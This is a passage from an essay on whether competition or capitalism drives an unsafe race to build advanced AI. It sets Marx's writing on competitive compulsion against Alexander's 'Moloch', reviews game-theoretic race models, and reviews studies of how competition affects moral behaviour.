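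In the same passage, Marx calls the Act a defeat for "the blind rule of the supply and demand laws" and a victory for social foresight. This blind rule is very close to what Alexander means by a system with nobody in charge. The address also quotes the official inquiry to which the Staffordshire potters had sent their petition. The inquiry reported that the potters were degenerating physically from one generation to the next, and that their condition would have been worse without constant recruitment from the surrounding country.

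Marx's other uses of Moloch are more theoretical. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, a manuscript from 1861 to 1863, he writes that capital earning compound interest "appears as a Moloch demanding the whole world as a sacrifice". The word "appears" matters because he is discussing what he calls fetishism, the mistake of seeing a relation between people as a power that belongs to a thing. To a moneylender, money seems to produce interest as a pear tree produces pears. The moneylender doesn't see the workers whose labour pays for the interest.

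In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx returns to the image while mocking the eighteenth-century writer Richard Price. Price had calculated that a penny invested at 5 percent at the birth of Christ would by his own day have grown into more gold than 150 million earths could contain. Marx replies that interest has to come out of somebody's work, and there are only so many workers and so many hours in a day. He uses the word "Moloch" for the endless claim on human labour that people imagine when they forget this. He ends the chapter by saying that accumulated wealth will dominate living workers only as long as particular social relations last.

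This gives the critics a better argument than a complaint about vocabulary, because naming the market after a demon may strengthen the illusion Marx was attacking. A demon seems eternal and bound by its nature to act as it does, whereas people made the market's arrangements and can change them. But Marx thought such illusions had power. As a young man, he asked whether the ancient Moloch had not really reigned, since people who believe in a god behave as though he exists.

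### When a market compels people

Marx's chapter on the working day gives too little support for his claim that the coercive laws of competition are specific to capitalism. Alexander's rats and early farmers also faced competition, and Marx quotes an ancient description of gold miners whose overseers beat them until they died at their work. Two later historians, Robert Brenner and Ellen Meiksins Wood, tried to show what is new about capitalist competition.

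In "Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe" (1976), Brenner asks why English farming became steadily more productive while French farming largely did not, although both countries had towns and trade. He attributes the difference to the terms on which people held land. Most French peasants had secure possession of their plots and could live off them. In England, landlords controlled most of the land and let much of it to tenants at market rents. A tenant who fell behind could lose his farm to someone who would pay more.

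Wood, in *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999), generalizes this into a distinction between markets as opportunities and markets as imperatives. For thousands of years, merchants bought goods where they were cheap and sold them where they were expensive, and peasants sold what they didn't eat. The market offered them a gain if they wanted it. It began to force people to cut costs only when they could no longer get what they needed to live in any other way.

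For example, suppose two families each grow 20 sacks of grain a year, eat 12 and sell 8 for £1 each. One owns its land and the other pays £6 a year in rent. Then their neighbours find a better way to farm, and the price falls to 50 pence, so each family earns only £4. The owners go without a few comforts and farm as before. The tenants must now sell 12 sacks to pay their rent, so they have to grow 24 or eat less, and even that won't be enough to keep the land if a neighbour offers the landlord £7. Both families sell in the same market against the same competitors, but only the tenants have to change how they farm.

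The philosopher Søren Mau extends the argument from farmers to everyone else in *Mute Compulsion* (2023), which takes its title from a phrase in *Capital*. Power over people usually works through violence or persuasion. Mau argues that capitalism adds a third kind, which acts on the conditions people need to live. A woman without land or savings takes a factory job because she needs the wages, so nobody has to threaten her or convince her that the factory is a good thing. Mau distinguishes the relation between owners and workers from the competition between firms, and thinks the compulsion comes from both. Owners are subject to it too, although an owner who loses his business usually only has to work for wages, as his workers already did.

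If Brenner and Wood are right, the compulsion that the Staffordshire potters felt began at a particular point in history and is not a feature of all competition. That would correct the view that the modern market is just one more case of a struggle that has always existed in nature.

The Marxist account of competition doesn't refute the thesis that competition itself is the problem, because other kinds of rivalry compel people in other ways. In Brenner's account of feudalism, lords had to keep spending on armed followers and territory, because a lord who didn't would lose his lands to neighbours who did. Brenner calls this "political accumulation", and it was an arms race in a society with almost no capitalists.

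A trap also doesn't need compulsion. Steve would have gained by switching off his filter even if a second farm of his had supplied all his food. Dependence on the market explains why the last farmer still using a filter gives in, but not why the first was tempted to switch his off.

The argument does make a useful prediction about AI. A laboratory that has to raise money from investors every year is like the tenants, and one with a large endowment is like the family that owns its land. If dependence on the market is the main problem, the endowed laboratory should be noticeably more careful than the investor-funded one, even when it faces the same rivals, but the endowment should make little difference if the main problem is the prize for finishing first.

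### Marx and Alexander compared

| | Marx | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| **Impersonal force** | Coercive laws that act on kind and unkind employers alike | Incentives that nobody designed and nobody controls |
| **Origin** | Capitalist production, which has a beginning | Any setting with rivals, including evolution |
| **Who benefits** | Owners, at the expense of workers | A few winners for a while, and in the end nobody |
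| **Role of class** | Central, because workers bear the harm and can resist it | Small, because the rivals are mostly alike |
| **Remedy** | A law that workers force through, and eventually social control of production | An authority above all the rivals, and eventually a benevolent superintelligence |

The two accounts agree about the force itself. They disagree most about who gets hurt.

The thousand farmers on Alexander's lake are the victims of their own pollution, whereas competition among the Staffordshire pottery owners mostly harmed the children who worked for them. Competition also trapped the owners, but it did them less harm. If every owner had cut hours at once, all their costs would have risen together, so each might have lost very little.

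Anything that lets rivals agree will therefore probably help when they are also the victims, but when somebody else bears the harm, they may agree to continue it. In 1833 the silk manufacturers threatened to stop their works if they lost the right to employ children for ten hours a day. Parliament gave them an exemption, and a later investigation found that their stated reason, a shortage of older children, had been a deliberate lie. Marx remarks that capitalists first demand the *equal* exploitation of labour by all of them, which a uniform working day can satisfy whether it is long or short. He also points out that from 1349 onwards English employers used the state to make the working day longer. A pact among AI companies would also deserve suspicion, because most of the people it affected would have no part in writing it.

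Marx didn't think that changing the ownership of single firms would solve the problem either. In his 1864 address, he praised cooperative factories as an even greater victory than the ten-hour day, because they proved that large-scale production could do without a class of masters. But he concluded that scattered cooperatives would never free most workers, and that cooperation had to reach "national dimensions". He would probably not have been surprised if cooperatives sharing a lake had polluted it. He wanted production under a common plan, which would remove both competition and private profit, so we can't use his remedy to determine which of the two did the damage.

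### The critics of Moloch

Carrigan makes two complaints about Tegmark's interview with Lex Fridman. The first is that Tegmark sometimes uses Moloch as a synonym for capitalist competition, a "folkloric notion" that explains less than political economy, or even ordinary economics, would. The second is that Tegmark at other times seems to treat Moloch as a real force in the world and to attribute people's destructive motives to its influence. Carrigan finds this very strange in someone he regards as an ultra-rationalist.

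He is bothered by Tegmark's statement that Moloch is tricking us, and that we see the trick but "still have no choice but to fall for it". Without the demon, much of this is ordinary game theory, as in Alexander's lake example. But "no choice" is harder to defend, because the 26 potteries could see the trick and, unable to escape it by themselves, chose to ask for a law.

Their petition suggests a way to tell a real trap from an excuse. A company that would like to be careful but fears its rivals should welcome an enforceable, reasonably well-designed rule that binds all of them. If it blames competition for its conduct but lobbies against every such rule, competition isn't the whole explanation.

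Lovely's cover story for Jacobin, a socialist magazine, puts the case against capitalism most bluntly. In early 2024, people who feared extinction from AI were quarrelling with people who cared more about harms it was already causing, such as bias and surveillance. Lovely argued that this quarrel obscured a more important division, which he summed up as "capitalism versus humanity." Enormous companies were trying to make AI more powerful and profitable, while other groups wanted it to reflect values that often conflict with profit.

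The slogan rests on a claim about the motives of firms and governments. To an owner, an AI that could do any job would be an ideal employee, because it would never join a union or ask for wages. A firm that develops one can keep the profit and leave the risk to everyone else. A government has to weigh economic growth and military power against stability and popular support, so Lovely expects it to take more of the risk into account. He has also said that he was describing the industry as it exists, without claiming much about how AI would develop under a different system.

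With that qualification, his argument is plausible but no longer shows that capitalism is the *main* cause. Profit explains why a company might ignore harm to outsiders, as the lone owner of the lake might ignore harm to the village downstream. Whether a state would treat those outsiders better depends on how much it cares about them compared with keeping up with its military rivals, and the Soviet Union's weapons programmes are the obvious objection to assuming that it would.

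In his 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick uses Marx more directly than the other two do. Butterick is a lawyer, designer and programmer who is suing several AI companies on behalf of clients, so he is not a neutral observer. He quotes Marx's remark that workers needed time to learn to attack capital's use of machines rather than the machines themselves. He thinks most writing about AI risk repeats the early workers' mistake, because it looks for dangers in the new technology and overlooks the older economic process that the technology speeds up.

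His favourite precedent is a tomato harvester that the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s, which the political theorist Langdon Winner discussed in a 1980 essay. The machine worked very well, but only rich growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. None of this required a malfunction or malice. The machine came from a public university rather than a company seeking profit, but competition between growers determined how it affected people.

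Butterick expects AI to have a similar effect on a much larger scale. In his account, companies will replace workers with AI, and the workers will depend on AI firms for goods and services they once earned or received from the government. A company can cut off a customer who insults it, whereas a government must respect its critics' legal rights. Workers would lose their leverage, like Alexander's coffee pickers after the robot arrives. Butterick compares the result with the Gulf monarchies, which use oil revenue to give their citizens generous benefits but grant them no democratic rights.

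The "extinction" in his title therefore means the end of democratic possibility. He regards literal human extinction as an esoteric worry, like a lightning strike, and worries more about what happens if AI works as intended. A company could test its systems for years, release them safely and still bring about everything he fears. His essay is a strong argument that capitalism makes AI dangerous to democracy, but he says little about why developers would build something they can't control.

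Butterick's argument also describes a multipolar trap, though he never uses the term or mentions Moloch. Employers have a reason to replace staff with AI before their competitors do, but he calls it a poisoned chalice. The first law firm to replace staff cuts its costs. Once every firm can produce the same work with the same software, none has anything special to sell, so prices fall and so does the value of the firms. Each owner's decision is sensible on its own, but together they destroy the owners' advantage, and most of the gain goes to the companies that sold them the AI.

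### Which criticisms survive

The charge of mysticism is the weakest. Alexander personifies the system to show that nobody steers it, and Marx repeatedly used vampire imagery in his economics for a similar effect. People on the critics' own side also personify the system. Lovely reports that his left-wing friends like to describe capitalism as the real misaligned superintelligence.

Still, a writer can make the point without a demon. Butterick opens with the Grand Canyon, which a river carved with no plan and no concern for the dirt it carried away. This image avoids suggesting an evil will, but its fault is that nobody can negotiate with erosion, while a demon at least sounds like something people could fight.

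The claim that Moloch makes a recent arrangement look eternal is partly right. Brenner and Wood give good reasons to think that market compulsion is historically unusual, and an account that moves directly from competition among rats to competition among garment factories leaves this out. The omission hides a possible remedy, which is to give people another way to live if they lose a competition. A guaranteed income might allow an AI researcher to refuse work she thought was dangerous, just as land allowed a peasant to ignore a fall in the price of grain. It would do less to restrain a company that wanted to win.

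The criticism about class holds up best. Tegmark says "we" are all victims of Moloch, but the people deciding how fast to build AI may become extremely rich if it goes well, while most of those who would suffer if it went badly have no say. Accepting this criticism doesn't require accepting the rest of Marx, only that an analysis of a trap should cover the people outside it as well as the rivals inside, and whether any of those outsiders could force the rivals to stop. The fish-farm story has no outsiders, so Alexander has to invent a king.

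Alexander's defenders can reply that his concept covers arms races and cancer, which the concept of capitalism does not. Cancer offers little guidance about people, because people can sign treaties and petition Parliament and cells can't. Arms races are much closer to the case of AI. Some Marxists have tried to explain them as products of capitalism, but Brenner's account of feudal lords makes it hard to believe that they always are. Two governments racing to build the same weapon would need an agreement that both could verify, and neither a factory inspector nor a national labour movement could enforce one across the border.

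## What game-theoretic models of an AI race show

Economists can use a formal model to test whether rivals still cut corners when ownership is left out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) does this, and economists who model AI races still cite it. Its teams could be companies, armies or universities, because they differ only in how capable they are and how much they mind losing.

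### Racing to the Precipice

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

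A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill score, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team one point, while skill can add up to ten. If μ is 0.5, even the least skilled team beats any fully careful team if it drops every precaution.

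Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since research groups know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The teams are alike, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

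*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take every precaution if μ is at least *ne*. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

When μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If the five teams halve their enmity, each doubles its safety level to 0.4.

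Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own carelessness. The gain from cutting safety, ε*se*/μ, doesn't depend on the number of teams, *n*, but the expected harm, ε/*n*, shrinks as more teams join.

This is a multipolar trap, like the one on the fish farmers' lake. With five teams and full enmity, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-five chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.04. If all five took every precaution, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, five times as much.

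### When the teams know who is ahead

If every team's capability is public, only the size of the lead matters. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it by choosing a safety slightly below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader goes no higher than that and takes almost no precautions when its rival is close behind.

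The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

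The danger is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the three authors. Knowledge raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that its lead is small, compensates by taking risks. Adding teams nearly always raises the danger too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

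### Which terms an economic system could change

The model has no variables for profit, wages or ownership. Under its assumptions, rivalry is enough to produce a very dangerous race, which is probably the clearest argument that competition itself is the problem.

The model works less well as an argument against the capitalism thesis. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down, so a lone team would always choose complete safety. A critic of capitalism would reject that assumption. The model also has no outsiders like the villagers downstream of the lake.

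An economic system could still change several of the model's parameters. For example, the number of teams depends on who may enter the industry and on whether governments merge firms or break them up. A country could reduce its own teams to one by nationalising its laboratories, but this wouldn't reduce the number of countries in the race.

Enmity depends partly on how much a competitor would lose if a rival won. A company that would expect to go bankrupt has a high *e*, but owning a share of the rival's profits would lower it. Between governments, enmity is more likely to reflect fear of domination, and sharing profits would do little to reduce that fear. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

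In the model, a team that causes a disaster loses only the prize. If it also faced a penalty equal in value to the prize, and μ and *e* were both 1, the gain from cutting safety would fall to ε(2*s* − 1) and the loss would rise to 2ε/*n*, so *s* = ½ + 1/*n*. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would drop from 80 to 30 percent. With a hundred teams, it would still be below 50 percent. A penalty can therefore greatly reduce the risk even when the rivals are just as numerous and hostile, as long as someone is left to enforce it after a disaster.

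### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

Pharmaceutical companies seek profit, compete hard and gain a lot from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask why AI companies should be any different.

They think the most likely explanation is that drug makers bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulators can keep a drug off the market, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients avoid firms with a bad record. With these pressures, even a race to the bottom ends at a level of safety that most people can accept.

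The same pressures act on AI companies, but more weakly. Buyers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and often developers and regulators can't measure its safety either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so the company has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a thousand times worse. Companies can also move to a country with looser rules. And if progress came in a sudden leap, a developer might gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could react.

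Like the Factory Acts, the comparison with drugs counts against a simple version of the capitalism thesis. But Askell and her colleagues also say that a company certain to finish first would invest in safety only as far as regulators, courts and customers made it worthwhile. Their monopolist is less reliable than the lone team in Armstrong's model because the absence of rivals removes only one of its reasons to skimp on safety.

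Some researchers doubt that an industry's promises to police itself are enough. American chemical companies and nuclear plant operators each set up a self-policing scheme. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Armstrong's teams can choose how carefully to race, but they can't decide that nobody should build the AI. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, includes that option in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She starts with an ordinary arms race, where a side loses one unit by building weapons and takes ten units from the other if it builds alone. The first number in each cell is our payoff and the second is our rival's.

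| Arms race | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **We build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses ten units in a catastrophe. If they survive, the payoffs are the same as in the arms race.

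| 50 percent chance of catastrophe | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **We build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now our best choice is to do what the rival does. If he holds back, building would leave us one unit worse off, so we hold back too. If he builds, we prefer to build too. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, and both players prefer the one where neither builds.

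The game depends on the chance of catastrophe, *p*. With Grace's numbers, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is negative once *p* is above 45 percent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so a player should still hold back if *p* is above 90 percent. The players are in a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent and an assurance game between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, neither would build.

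These thresholds depend on the stakes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule. If winning has a value of *W* and a catastrophe has a value of −*D*, then whenever *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), the best response to a rival who holds back is to hold back too. The threshold varies depending on how bad someone thinks a catastrophe would be. It is 50 percent if they think it would be as bad as winning would be good, 10 percent if nine times as bad, and 1 percent if 99 times as bad.

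The post is a reply to people who think restraint is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and that the threat of retaliation then keeps the peace. He thinks building a superintelligence is equivalent to firing it, because if a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, we have nothing left to retaliate with. In his view, deterrence could therefore work only for people who put the chance of doom well above 50 percent. The post's answer is that restraint doesn't have to depend on retaliation. Someone who expects to die if he builds a superintelligence already has a reason not to, as long as he believes his rivals will hold back too.

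That belief has to be strong. In Grace's second table, if we think the rival will build with probability *r*, holding back is worth −10*r* and building is worth −1 − 5*r*, so holding back is better only if *r* is below 20 percent. We would have to be more than 80 percent sure that the rival will hold back, even though both of us would much prefer that nobody built anything. This is why Askell and her colleagues put trust first among the conditions that help rivals cooperate.

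The rivals also have to agree about the danger. If our rival thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, he believes he is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build. Even if we are sure the chance is 50 percent, our best reply to a builder is still to build, so one optimist can start a race among pessimists. The result also depends on whose *W* we use. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that the head of a laboratory might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Someone who feels that way may accept odds that nobody else would.

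In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs punishment, as Steve's Filter Pact did. In an assurance game, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so reliable inspection might be enough. Inspection is much easier to arrange than punishment between governments that have no higher authority over them.

Grace also questions whether we should race even against a rival who won't stop. In another of her models, each side's safety research also helps its rival, but half as much. She assumes that a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, that the rival is somewhat worse than us at using a safe AI, and that it puts all its effort into speed. Our best policy is then to put all our effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than improving our chance of winning. She reasonably says the model probably isn't very good, and the result requires a rival who will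 use our research. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's own precautions count, so our safety research can't make a rival safer.

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In his model, two players choose when to deploy a powerful AI, and a catastrophe destroys both of them whoever causes it. Because the loss is the same for the winner and the loser, it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters neither player and only widens what he calls the "suicide region", where both deploy although each expects to lose by doing so.

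Tan and Grace disagree mainly about what the rival is doing. Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will deploy whatever we do, so only the right-hand column of Grace's table applies. He contrasts his result with that of a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before the race starts and find that both sides can hold back if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. If both results are right, an agreement is far easier to reach before the race starts than after.

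### Models of market structure, liability and the state

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more hopeful model of a race that is already going on. Two firms that care only about their profits choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at its own steady speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

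The main analysis covers equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is to race. When it is high, the firms slow to the pace of safety research, and in between they may do either. Grace's tables have the same three zones, but here the firms watch each other over time and can hold back without a conscience or a government to restrain them.

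Suppose that profits grow 4 percent a year if both firms race, that safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms slow down to match safety, their profits grow 2 percent a year. Both are better off slowing down than racing if the risk of disaster is more than roughly 2 percent a year, although each could still be tempted to race ahead.

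Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing. Ownership can therefore affect the outcome, because investors who want quick returns make a company less patient. They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This looks like the opposite of Armstrong's result about information. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so information can frighten them into taking risks but can't help them catch a cheat and respond.

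Other recent models vary the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds, much as in Tan's suicide region.

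Li Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from rivalry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, three laboratories racing each other take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the rule.

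In Gan's model, the laboratories hurry for two reasons. Speed improves each one's odds of winning the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90 percent of the gap in risk disappears. If he removes the other cause first, the contest accounts for less of the gap. Its average share over the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent when he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

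These percentages are limited evidence on whether competition is the problem, because Gan calculates its share as a remainder. He assumes how fast the laboratories race, works out how much of that speed impatience and the unpaid danger can explain, and sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest. His figures would therefore count as competition anything else that makes real laboratories hurry, such as a founder's ambition or pressure from lenders. He describes the numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate. His common rule also leaves out harm to people outside the laboratories, so even its 69 months might be too fast for everyone else.

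Gan's most interesting result for a critic of capitalism is that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings at once, even though they would still be private firms seeking profit. In the model, any advance would then move all of them forward together, so none could get ahead and each would bear all of the danger that its research added. Gan admits that real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too. Still, the example suggests that private ownership of *knowledge* may do more to drive a race than private ownership of companies.

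In his model, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because the others only partly match its slowdown. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. He expects it to have little effect on speed, because each company still has as much to gain from going faster.

More competition doesn't always mean less safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes the product firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, though the supplier may invest too little because others receive part of the benefit. The risks considered include toxic output and misinformation. Customers can notice at least some of these and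 switch to a competitor, as Americans could refuse bad coffee in Alexander's example. They can't do that after a catastrophe, so the result probably doesn't apply to the kind of danger the other models describe.

Liability makes a company bear a risk that it would otherwise share. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always has the higher immediate payoff. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, it earns 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a rival that develops safely, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against one that doesn't. But each unsafe choice also adds to the company's own risk of a setback, so gaining speed this way is a gamble. Raising the maximum risk, as a liability law would in effect do, makes the gamble worse without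 changing the prize or the number of rivals.

Tan also recommends liability, and sharing the prize so that the loser has less to fear. In his model, the penalty has to be at least twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. He recognises that nobody could collect it after an extinction, but he thinks the threat would still help because small and large disasters come from the same failures. It would help less between countries, since no court can force a government to pay a fine.

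The state can also join the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve matters in some circumstances, as can mergers and limits on resources. The benefit of public entry depends heavily on that caution. In Armstrong's model, a public laboratory that hated losing as much as its five private rivals would act as a sixth team and raise the chance of disaster from 80 to 83 percent.

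## Studies of people and organisations under competition

In most of the models, rivals cut corners whenever they gain by it. Real people have scruples and habits, so they may behave better or worse than the models predict. Some studies of their behaviour also show whether competition does harm when nobody can profit.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether competition affects how morally people behave, a question related to Adam Smith and Marx's disagreement over whether markets civilise people or do the opposite. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version, and chose their own measure of moral behaviour. The organisers ran all 45 experiments in January 2022 with 18,123 randomly assigned people, about 400 per design. They included every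 result, so no team could distort the average by withholding an uninteresting one.

In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence per correct answer. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a random opponent, and the team measured how much people exaggerated. In another experiment, people moved sliders and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In its competitive version, the best of 25 players at the slider task won £10. In a third, players could win only symbolic medals for doing well, and then could add to or reduce one another's money.

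On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive version would behave worse than a random person from the other version about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. The evidence was weaker in the half of the designs that the teams had rated more highly.

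Results varied widely between designs. By the teams' own analyses, behaviour was worse under competition in eight designs, better in two and not clearly different in 35. Samples of 400 produce some variation by chance, but Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.169, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would *improve* behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of competition in general.

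Winning the competition earned people money in 35 of the designs but not in the other ten. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, but with just ten designs in the second group, they could have detected only a large one.

One of the teams analysed its own data further and found that people who lost a number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners didn't change. The Conversation (2023) published this as an exploratory result that nobody had yet replicated. If it holds up, the danger comes from falling behind, which would fit Armstrong's model, where teams that learn they are weak take more risks.

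In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in "Morals and Markets" (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. When people decided alone, about 46 percent accepted €10 or less. When they had to bargain with a buyer, about 72 percent did, and in a market with several buyers and sellers, about 76 percent did. People could gain money in every version, so private gain alone can't explain the difference.

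But a market changes several things at once. A seller shares responsibility with a buyer, sees what other people accept, and gets many chances to give in. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later gave people deciding alone repeated chances as well, and concluded that the repetition, rather than the market, had eroded their morals. Huber and colleagues call the follow-up experiments as a whole inconclusive.

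### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail, which adds to the pollution everyone breathes. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer may be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

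Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests carried out at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, then compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same area. Each extra competitor raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

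Stations cluster in busy districts, which may differ in other ways. For example, mechanics who work near each other might share tricks. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that tested only the vehicles of their owners, which were city governments, universities and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.

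A rule change provided a better test. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this leaves some of its self-checks unfinished. Cars built up to 2000 could pass with two unfinished checks and newer cars with only one, so the newer cars were harder to pass dishonestly. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

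The same garages tested both groups of cars, and their owners, profit motive and competitors were the same for both. Making the test harder to fake seems to have been enough to stop the race to the bottom, much as fixed working hours did in the English textile mills.

About three-quarters of new stations stopped testing within two years. Their pass rates rose about four times as much with each competitor as those of established stations, but a new station with no competitor nearby was stricter than an established one. The larger rise seems to support Wood's argument that people behave differently when they depend on the market to survive, but the new stations' need to survive made them more lenient only where a rival could take their customers.

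Carmakers are closer in size to AI companies than garages are. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, an article from Northwestern University's business school, describes a study that found more cheating by carmakers where competition was fiercer. The researchers compared emissions on the road with the strictness of the rules and the intensity of competition, which they measured by each company's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead. They avoided laboratory measurements because Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected tests.

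### Profit without a rival, and competition that improves quality

If profit were the whole problem, removing competitors would make little difference. The New York stations with no competitor within 0.2 miles provide a rough test. Of these, 10.9 percent were among the strictest tenth of all stations, only slightly more than the 9.1 percent of stations with a competitor that close. Another 9.6 percent were among the most lenient tenth. The lone stations weren't true monopolies, though, since a driver could go to a garage half a mile away.

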